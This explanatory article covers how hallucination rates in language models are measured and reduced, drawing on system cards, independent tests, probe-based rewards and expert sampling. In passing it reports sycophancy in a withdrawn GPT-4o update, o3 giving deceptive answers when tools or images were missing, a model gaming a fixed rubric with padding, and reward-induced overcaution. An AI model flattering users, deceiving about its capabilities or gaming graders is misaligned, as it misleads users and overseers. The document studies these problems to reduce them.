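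The smaller model changed much more. It gave almost as many right answers as o4-mini but about a third as many wrong ones, and it apparently abstained on half the questions. If o4-mini had abstained on half the questions at random, about 12% of its responses would have been right and 36% wrong. The new model therefore chose when to abstain much better than chance. Training with a reward that ranks abstentions above errors produced a similar pattern in earlier experiments, but OpenAI does not disclose whether it used such a reward here.

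### Tests on real conversations

For GPT-5, OpenAI also used prompts representative of real ChatGPT conversations, with search on. A language model with web access graded the answers. OpenAI's *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)*, a chart from the card, gives these rates:

| Model | Incorrect claims | Responses with a major error | Correct claims per response |
|---|---|---|---|
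| o3 | 12.7% | 22.0% | 7.7 |
| gpt-5-thinking | 4.5% | 4.8% | 7.2 |
| GPT-4o | 12.9% | 20.6% | 6.8 |
| gpt-5-main | 9.6% | 11.6% | 5.9 |

OpenAI gives no abstention rate for this test, but the last column helps show whether a model avoided errors by writing less. The figures imply that false claims fell from about 1.1 per response for o3 to 0.3 for gpt-5-thinking, while correct claims fell by only 6%. The faster model that succeeded GPT-4o, gpt-5-main, made about 38% fewer false claims than GPT-4o and 13% fewer correct ones.

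The absolute rates are less certain. People who independently checked the grader's claims agreed with its verdicts 75% of the time. OpenAI inspected the disagreements and found that the grader tended to catch more real errors than the people did. That is plausible, since human raters miss many errors, but disagreement on a quarter of the checked claims is large compared with an error rate of 4.5%.

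OpenAI also tested the models on public prompts that call for long answers, using o3 as the grader. According to OpenAI's *Average Hallucination Rate (Browsing Enabled)*, 1.0% of gpt-5-thinking's claims in biographies were wrong, compared with 5.7% of o3's. With search off, o3's error rate was still more than five times as high, so access to search during the test cannot explain the whole gap. The gap on SimpleQA is much smaller, possibly because a model can choose which facts to include in a long answer but must supply one particular fact to answer a short question.

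Rates from different system cards are hard to compare. Aigazine, a news site, reports that 1.1% of GPT-5 Thinking's claims were incorrect in the later GPT-5.2 card, about a quarter of the 4.5% in the original card. Both cards used prompts designed to resemble real conversations. If the report is accurate, the prompts, the grading or the model version must have changed. In the later card, the rate was 1.5% for GPT-5.1 Thinking and 0.8% for GPT-5.2 Thinking.

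### Independent tests

Results from outside tests are more mixed. Vectara, a company that measures how often models depart from a text they are given, found almost no difference between GPT-5 and GPT-4o. TechRadar's *Tests reveal that ChatGPT-5 hallucinates less than GPT-4o did* reports rates of 1.4% for GPT-5 and 1.49% for GPT-4o. An automatic detector grades the output, and the model doesn't need search because the facts are in the text. This result is consistent with OpenAI's figures, since a model can improve at stating facts about the world without improving at following a document.

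GPT-5 did worse without web access in a test that Akari Asai of the Allen Institute for AI ran for *Nature*. Human Progress reports that GPT-5 with web access scored 55% for correctness on open-ended computer science questions, based partly on how well citations supported its statements. Human experts scored 54%, and the institute's own literature-review system scored 57%.

Artificial Analysis, a company that benchmarks models, gave GPT-5.5 a hallucination rate of 86% after its release in April 2026. The newsletter writer karozieminski explains that this rate covers only the questions the model didn't answer correctly, and is the share of those on which it made something up instead of abstaining. GPT-5.5 answered 57% of all questions correctly, a record for that test, so it was wrong on about 37% of them. Abstentions and partly correct answers accounted for the other 6% or so.

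The same calculation on SimpleQA would give rates of 89% for gpt-5-thinking and 33% for gpt-5-thinking-mini, although their error rates over all questions were 40% and 26%. This rate describes how a model behaves when it doesn't know the answer. The share of a model's answers that are false is instead the number of wrong answers divided by the number of questions it answered.

### Conversations that users flagged

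OpenAI tests new models on ChatGPT conversations that users of earlier models flagged as containing factual errors. It removes identifying details from the conversations and measures how often the new model makes errors on them. These conversations are one of three prompt sets in OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026). The second set contains prompts typical of fact-heavy conversations, and the third contains difficult medical, legal and financial prompts, which OpenAI calls "high stakes".

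The 2026 releases produced these results:

| Model | Compared with | Prompts | Reported change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, April | GPT-5.4 | Flagged | 3% fewer responses with an error |
| GPT-5.5 Instant, May | GPT-5.3 Instant | High stakes | 52.5% fewer hallucinated claims |
| | | Flagged | 37.3% fewer inaccurate claims |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, first release | GPT-5.5 | Flagged | Slightly fewer errors |
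| GPT-5.6 Sol, August update | GPT-5.5 Instant | All three sets | Error rates about 60% lower |
| GPT-6 Astra, September | GPT-5.6 Sol | Flagged | Substantially fewer errors |

The Verge (2026) reported the two percentages for GPT-5.5 Instant, and the August result comes from OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026). For both releases, the grader was a language model with web access. In describing the flagged-conversation tests, OpenAI gives no abstention rates and doesn't say whether the tested models could search. It also warns that these prompts are deliberately difficult, so the error rates are much higher than in ordinary use.

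The newest result comes from OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which reports that Astra made substantially fewer errors than GPT-5.6 Sol and was significantly less likely to repeat the specific error a user had flagged. The improvement was greatest at the fastest settings, where the model reasons least. An appendix dated 22 September reports similar improvements for two cheaper models, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna.

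The small improvement in GPT-5.5 shows why it matters whether errors are counted per claim or per response. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), its individual claims were 23% more likely to be correct than those of GPT-5.4, but it made more claims per response. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 10% of claims are false and errors are independent. About 65% of responses with ten claims then contain an error. If the share of false claims falls by 23%, to 7.7%, but responses grow to 13 claims, about 65% of responses still contain an error.

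Counting repeated errors is a narrower measure than counting all errors. OpenAI found that GPT-5.6 Sol repeated flagged errors significantly less often than GPT-5.5 but made only slightly fewer errors overall. Some responses that avoided the flagged error may therefore have contained a different one.

### What users do not flag

Flagged conversations are a biased sample of a model's errors because users miss some errors and don't bother to report others. A user is more likely to spot a wrong address for their own employer than a wrong dose for an unfamiliar drug.

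Suppose a model makes 500 obvious errors and 500 subtle ones, and users flag 20% of the obvious errors and 2% of the subtle ones. A test set built from these flags contains 100 obvious errors and 10 subtle ones. A new model that fixes 80% of the obvious errors and none of the subtle ones makes 73% fewer errors on this test, but only 40% fewer in total. If developers also train on the flagged errors, the model gets the least correction for errors that users find hardest to detect.

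The choice of conversations can also favour a new model over the one that users complained about. If two equally accurate models fail on different questions, the second will look better on a test built from the first model's failures.

Random samples of conversations avoid this selection. For GPT-5.5, OpenAI took conversations broadly representative of recent use, replaced the last answer in each with one from the new model and labelled the results automatically. The rate of fabricated facts appeared higher than for GPT-5.4 Thinking. OpenAI suspected false alarms, because removing identifying details from a conversation can make a faithful answer look invented. For GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI described fabricated facts as very rare overall and acknowledged that its judge for detecting them had lower precision.

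### The withdrawn GPT-4o update

User ratings can also do harm when developers train on them directly. In spring 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o that had made the model sycophantic, or too ready to flatter users and agree with them. OpenAI said that the update's training signals included users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

A thumbs-up or thumbs-down rating records whether a user liked an answer. A user who holds a false belief may give a thumbs-up to an answer that confirms it and a thumbs-down to a correction. Because the ratings were only one of the signals, the episode does not show how much of the change they caused. OpenAI's account concerned sycophancy and includes no measurements of factual errors.

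OpenAI restored the earlier version and changed its system prompt, the instructions given to a model before each conversation. It noted that system prompts affect a model less than further training does. For GPT-5, it therefore scored answers in realistic conversations for sycophancy and used the score as a reward signal in training. On a fixed set of test conversations, the sycophancy score fell from 0.145 for GPT-4o to 0.052 for gpt-5-main. In early tests with real users, sycophantic answers became 69% less common for free users and 75% for paying users.

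GPT-5 had a router that sent each question to either a fast model or a reasoning model. OpenAI continuously trained the router on signals that included when users switched models, which responses they preferred, and measured correctness. This training could affect how often users saw hallucinations without changing either model, because the reasoning model made about half as many false claims per response as the fast one.

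### What developers disclose about feedback

The most specific disclosure about feedback against fabrication describes how OpenAI trained gpt-5-thinking on tasks it could not complete. OpenAI disabled search tools, removed images that a question referred to, or set impossible programming tasks, then rewarded the model for admitting that it could not do what was asked. In tests with similar obstacles, gpt-5-thinking gave deceptive responses 11% of the time when browsing tools were broken, compared with 61% for o3, and 9% of the time when images were missing, compared with 87% for o3.

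The improvement was smaller on AbstentionBench, a public set of unanswerable and poorly specified questions. There, gpt-5-thinking abstained on 53% of the questions where it should have, compared with 44% for o3. The model's greater willingness to admit that an image is missing seems to have carried over only partly to other unanswerable questions. However, OpenAI did not publish a version of GPT-5 trained without these rewards, so the contribution of feedback is uncertain even here.

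The same difficulty in separating causes affects every comparison between releases. OpenAI trained GPT-5 both to search more effectively and to hallucinate less when relying on its own knowledge, and the training data and the models may also have changed. Only a developer could separate these causes, by training otherwise identical models with and without a particular kind of feedback.

Information about other companies' methods is also limited. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a summary of Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, describes reducing hallucination as a core training objective. It reports that the model did better than earlier Claude models on nearly every measure of honesty.

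The training and hallucination sections of OpenAI's cards don't disclose how many people labelled factual errors, what expertise they had, or how much of the feedback came from automated graders. They also don't give the reward for a wrong answer relative to an abstention. Cards up to August 2026 mention information from users, human trainers and researchers as part of the training data, but the description for Astra mentions only "diverse datasets".

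OpenAI does not specify whether it uses flagged conversations for training as well as testing, or whether the grader that measures factual errors also supplied rewards. If the grader did supply rewards, the reported improvements may overstate the real ones.

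## Feedback where errors are expensive to detect

A program can check a birthday against a record with very little computation. Labeling a harder statement reliably may take an afternoon of an expert's time, a series of searches, a laboratory experiment or months of reading a proof. In June 2025 the mathematician Terence Tao doubted that AI could yet solve Olympiad problems in real time, partly because training on long proofs requires so much checking. "You can't hire enough humans to grade those," he said, as quoted in The Decoder's *OpenAI’s math gold hints that AI may soon tackle even longer*. A month later an OpenAI model solved five of the six Olympiad problems, and three former Olympiad winners graded its proofs. Experts can grade one test this way, but a training run can need millions of rewards.

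The main strategy is to buy a limited number of reliable labels, train a cheap grader to imitate them, and use that grader for everything else. If a reliable label costs *C*, a cheap one costs *c*, and the grader needs *m* reliable labels to learn from, then *n* rewards cost

$$mC+nc\quad\text{instead of}\quad nC.$$

When *c* is tiny, the cheap grader saves money once training needs more rewards than the *m* labels already bought, but it reproduces the costly grader's systematic mistakes and adds some of its own. It may also grade parts of an answer less accurately than the whole. For example, the detector built by Fonseca and colleagues had an AUROC of 0.91 for whole answers but at most 0.76 for individual tokens.

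### Rewards read from a model's internal states

Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026), in *Features as Rewards*, applied this strategy to long factual answers. They had Google's Gemma-3-12B-IT answer about 20,000 questions four times each, on subjects such as medicine, law and history. The larger Gemini 2.5 Pro then split the answers into claims and checked each claim twice with web search, and a verdict was kept only if both checks agreed. Of nearly five million claims, Gemini labeled 65.5% supported and 22.9% unsupported, and left the rest undecided. The average answer contained about 65 claims, 15 of them unsupported.

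These labels were used to train two probes on Gemma's internal states. One finds where a claim begins and ends, and the other estimates the probability that the claim is false. If the estimate is at least 70%, the model has to reconsider the claim in a separate context. It can maintain, retract or correct the claim, and it then writes a short continuation that reflects its decision. In one example, the trained model cited a nonexistent 2018 article in *Advanced Materials*, then added that it was not familiar with the paper and that the reader should check the citation.

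Before training, Gemma was poor at fixing claims that Gemini had labelled unsupported. When it reconsidered them, it maintained 39.5%, tried to correct 47.7% and retracted 12.8%. Gemini judged 69.4% of the retractions successful but only 14.7% of the corrections. Two further probes, one for retractions and one for corrections, were trained to predict these grades, and their predictions served as the reward. Gemma wrote 32 continuations for each flagged claim, and reinforcement learning favoured those with above-average rewards. The maximum reward was 0.95 for a correction but only about 0.65 for a retraction, because retracting is easier. Gemma also judged style, and vague continuations received no reward.

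The reward probes read the internal states of a frozen copy of the original Gemma while it processed text from the model in training. If the probes had read the states of the model in training, that model could have raised its reward by changing those states without improving its text. With the frozen copy, it could affect its reward only through its text. It could still find wording that misleads the probes, but Prasad and colleagues saw no sign that this was easier to learn than the intended behaviour.

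The headline result is a 58% reduction in hallucinations, which combines three effects:

| Stage | False claims per answer | Share of the original errors removed |
|---|---|---|
| Original Gemma | 17.5 | – |
| Trained model's own first answers | 15.8 | 10 points |
| Retractions and corrections inserted as the model writes | 9.6 | 35 points |
| Successful retractions and corrections counted as repairs | 7.4 | 13 points |

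Only the first 10 points come from the trained model's own first answers, so a developer who runs the model without the probes gets only those 10. The number of claims per answer hardly changed, so the model did not achieve this by writing less.

The 35 points come from answers making fewer false claims after a phrase such as "actually, let me check that" is inserted. The total number of claims also fell, from about 63 to 59, but useful content was not lost, since the number of claims that Gemini did not call false rose slightly, from about 48 to 50. The last 13 points come from counting a false claim as repaired if a retraction or correction follows it, even though the claim remains in the answer.

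Much of the effect also occurs without reinforcement learning. The original Gemma achieved a reduction of about 31% with the same probes and insertions. Ordinary fine-tuning on the data used for the reward probes raised this to 39.4% in a single run, but did not make the model's first answers more accurate.

Prasad and colleagues sampled 256 continuations per flagged claim from the original Gemma and compared two ways of choosing the best one. Choosing with the probes repaired about 34% of the errors, while choosing by Gemma's own ratings out of ten repaired about 22%. In an earlier version of the project, training on Gemma's own ratings made the model hallucinate more. Gemma's internal states evidently contained information missing from its ratings, but the probes needed labels from a grader with web search to extract it.

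### What the cheap grader saves and what it inherits

Prasad and colleagues needed about 9.8 million rewards for the first 300 training steps. At $35 per thousand searches, Gemini would have cost at least $344,064, or 3.5 cents per rewarded intervention. The probes used about $3,818 of computing time, or 0.04 cents per intervention. The researchers report this as a roughly 90-fold saving.

The comparison leaves out the cost of the labels used to train the probes. Checking five million claims twice, in batches of ten, takes about a million requests to Gemini, and grading the practice interventions takes another 660,000. If each request involved one paid search at the same price, this would add about $58,000, bringing the total to $62,000 and cutting the saving to between five- and sixfold. This initial cost does not grow with the length of training, so the saving on a longer run would be closer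 to the 90-fold figure.

Gemini both labeled the training data and measured the results, so the final test cannot reveal mistakes that the probes learned from Gemini. Prasad and colleagues checked more than 500 random examples by hand, using their own web searches, but they do not report what share of the labels they found wrong.

The probes also make mistakes. With insertions switched on, they caught 56% of the false claims, and about 85% of their alarms were correct, which left roughly one wrongly flagged true claim per answer. The original Gemma maintained between 29% and 44% of these true claims, depending on the run. The trained model maintained almost none, because the reward gave points for retracting and correcting claims but not for maintaining them. The 58% figure already subtracts the resulting damage, but readers still see true statements withdrawn.

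In about 3% of answers, a wrong retraction disrupted the rest of the answer. When asked about *Silverthorne Lumber Co. v. United States*, a real Supreme Court case, the model first correctly repaired an error, then said it knew of no such case, and then alternated between discussing the case and denying any knowledge of it.

### Medical answers checked by search

In *Baichuan-M3*, Dou, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained a medical language model with a reward that uses search to check individual claims against clinical guidelines and other authoritative sources. A single round of training can produce thousands of claims, too many to search for one by one, so they reduced the amount of searching needed.

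GPT-5 was good at extracting claims but too slow, so the researchers trained a model with 8 billion parameters to imitate it. This model found 72.8% of the claims GPT-5 found, compared with 30.5% for an untrained model of the same size. The researchers also stored every verdict for reuse, because answers to the same medical question often repeat claims in different words. The share of claims with a stored verdict rose from below 40% to about 80%, and the number of searches fell by about 85%.

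Reusing a verdict is risky where small differences matter, because the system may treat two claims about slightly different doses as the same claim and apply the wrong verdict. Dou and colleagues respond by grouping similar claims and giving more weight to those central to the answer. But that step also relies on similarity of meaning, so it may not separate the two doses either.

The penalty for refuted or uncertain claims increases with the quality of the rest of the answer, which is scored from 0 to 1 on separate medical criteria. The penalty has about 8% of its full weight at a score of 0.8 and about 92% at 0.9. A constant penalty had made the model overcautious and lowered its medical scores. Scaling the penalty by quality avoids this, but weak answers are barely penalized for false claims.

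With this reward, refuted claims fell from 4.68% to 2.45% and uncertain ones from 3.64% to 2.07%. The model's score on HealthBench, a test of medical answers, fell only from 66.2 to 65.1. The final test used GPT-5 to extract claims and ran new searches, so the model cannot have gained by exploiting stale verdicts. But the test used the same kind of search agent as the training, and the paper does not compare the agent's verdicts with physicians' judgements.

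Dou and colleagues also used probes to test whether the model internally held its remaining false claims to be true. It did for 44.9% of them, a higher share than before the training. The researchers conclude that the reward mainly stopped the model from contradicting its own knowledge and that the remaining errors are predominantly "honest", although 44.9% is less than half.

### Directing experts to the doubtful cases

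Experts can do more with the same hours if a model first narrows down what they need to read. In the *Baichuan-M3* project, a fixed list of criteria had led an earlier model to earn points with padding and stock phrases. For the new model, an AI agent looks for answers that score highly but have hidden faults and drafts new criteria to catch them. Experts then vet the drafts. A new criterion takes effect only if many answers violate it, and the system retires it once the violations stop. Each expert decision can therefore affect thousands of rewards, though the paper does not measure how much the experts contributed.

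A critic model does something similar for a single answer by pointing out possible errors for a reviewer to check. If an answer has 20 claims and an expert needs 15 minutes to check each one, checking them all takes five hours, but checking only three flagged by a critic takes 45 minutes. The audits in Huang and colleagues' study of research reports similarly combined specialists and AI agents.

A reviewer who checks only the claims a critic flags cannot find the errors it missed. If an answer contains four false claims and the critic flags two of them, the reviewer can confirm at most two. Developers should therefore treat the claims the critic did not flag as unlabelled, because counting them as correct would teach the next grader to miss the same errors.

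Prasad and colleagues suggest another form of selection, in which a costlier verifier takes over when the probe is unsure. An invented set of 1,000 claims shows the possible gain. The cheap grader labels a claim false if its estimated probability of being false is above one half, and tosses a coin at exactly one half:

| Estimated probability of being false | Number of claims | Expected wrong labels |
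|---|---|---|
| 3% | 800 | 24 |
| 50% | 100 | 50 |
| 95% | 100 | 5 |

Experts remove 50 of the 79 wrong labels if they check the 100 claims in the middle row, but about 8 if they check 100 claims at random.

This works only if the estimates are well calibrated. A popular misconception may receive an estimate of 3%, and then no expert sees it. Prasad and colleagues found their probes well calibrated, but they measured this against Gemini's labels, so their test would miss any misconception that Gemini shares. Experts therefore also need to review some randomly chosen claims, including ones the grader is confident about.

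### Formal proofs

In mathematics a program can sometimes replace the expert. Someone rewrites the proof in a formal language such as Lean, and the program checks that each step follows from the definitions and the steps before it. Developers can use the verdict as a reward without trusting a human or model grader. When OpenAI released *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* in August 2026, all ten results came with Lean proofs. Quartz (2026) reported that the files contained no "sorry", the keyword that marks an unproved step.

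A much larger release in October was only partly checked. OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, in 372 groups of related results. According to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*, the model had worked on roughly 4,000 problems, and OpenAI warned that results without a Lean version could contain errors. Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026) reports that about 42% of the main results have a formal proof, and that the day after publication OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error and revised fourteen others.

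Those 17 manuscripts are 2.4% of the total, but this is not an error rate, because nobody could have reviewed the whole collection in a day. The average result took computing equivalent to about three hours of ChatGPT Pro, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI shares summaries of math problems solved by its unreleased model*. Experts usually need months or years to review a major result, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*. A model can therefore produce proofs far faster than people can label them. When review is this slow, abstention is valuable too. OpenAI's Olympiad model gave no answer to the sixth problem, which Scientific American presented as progress on hallucination. This also spared the graders from finding the flaw in a wrong proof.

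A complete Lean proof is very reliable evidence that an argument is correct, but the lack of one does not show that the argument is wrong, since it may be correct but not yet formalised. If a developer gave a reward of 1 to formalised proofs and 0 to all others, training would also penalise correct work in fields that are hard to formalise. Program tests have the opposite limitation, because only a failure is conclusive.

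Formal checking also requires an expert to compare the formal statement with the announced result. Lean verifies the theorem as written in its own language, so if that version omits a condition, the proof may establish something different. Comparing the statements is usually much quicker than reading the whole proof. According to Techno-Science, a formal proof does not show that a result is new or important. The independent group of mathematicians that OpenAI consulted asks laboratories to supply formal proofs whenever possible, but Exame's *OpenAI divulga 722 manuscritos matemáticos criados por IA ainda não lançada* (2026) stresses that the consultation was not an endorsement of the proofs.

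### Correcting an error rate by sampling

Most subjects have no equivalent of Lean, but a small random sample of expert labels can still show how far a cheap grader is off. Suppose that a grader calls 8% of 10,000 answers wrong. Experts label 300 of the answers, chosen at random, and find 11% wrong. The grader had called 7% of the same 300 wrong, which is 4 points too low, so the corrected estimate for all 10,000 is

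$$8\%+(11\%-7\%)=12\%.$$

The experts' sample alone would give 11%. The correction adds one percentage point because the grader found fewer errors in the sample than in the full set, which suggests that the sample was slightly better than average.

The uncertainty depends on how often the experts and the grader disagree about individual answers. Let *u* be the share of the sample that only the experts called wrong, and *v* the share that only the grader called wrong. The standard error of the corrected estimate is then about

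$$\sqrt{\frac{u+v-(u-v)^2}{300}},$$

and the 95% margin is 1.96 times as large. The experts found 33 wrong answers and the grader 21, but these figures are compatible with very different graders:

| Called wrong by both | Only by the experts | Only by the grader | Corrected estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 21 | 12 | 0 | 12% ± 2.2 points |
| 15 | 18 | 6 | 12% ± 3.2 points |
| 5 | 28 | 16 | 12% ± 4.3 points |

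The experts' labels alone give 11% ± 3.5 points. In the middle row, the grader's 10,000 verdicts improve precision only about as much as 75 more expert labels would. In the last row, the grader is so unreliable that the correction makes the estimate less precise. A developer can limit this problem by multiplying the grader's adjustment by a weight *w*, so the estimate becomes 11% + *w* × (8% − 7%). The best weight in the middle row is about 0.65, which gives 11.6% ± 3.0 points.

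More expert labels are worth buying if they could change a decision. With the middle grader, the true rate probably lies between 8.8% and 15.2%. The 300 labels are therefore enough if the developer requires an error rate below 20% to release the model, but not if the limit is 10%. Halving the margin takes four times as many labels, or 1,200, and a margin of one point takes about 3,000. To distinguish between two models with error rates of 12% and 10%, a developer would need at least 1,500 labels for each.

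These calculations assume that the experts are right. If experts often disagree, a second opinion on the same 300 answers may be more useful than first opinions on 300 new ones. The calculations also assume a random sample. Labels from selective review overrepresent doubtful cases, so before using them in an estimate, a developer has to record each answer's chance of selection and weight the answer by the inverse of that chance. An answer with a one-in-ten chance then counts ten times as much as one that was certain to be chosen.

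The correction applies only to the average. It does not show which answers the grader misjudged, so fixing individual rewards requires retraining the grader on the answers where it and the experts disagreed. The correction also stops being valid once the model changes. Suppose that training against this grader lowers the error rate it measures from 8% to 3%, and that on 300 new random answers the experts mark 9% wrong and the grader marks 3%. The corrected rate has fallen from 12% to 9%, a drop of three points instead of the grader's five. The margin of error on that drop is about four points, so the experts' labels are not yet enough to show that the model has improved.
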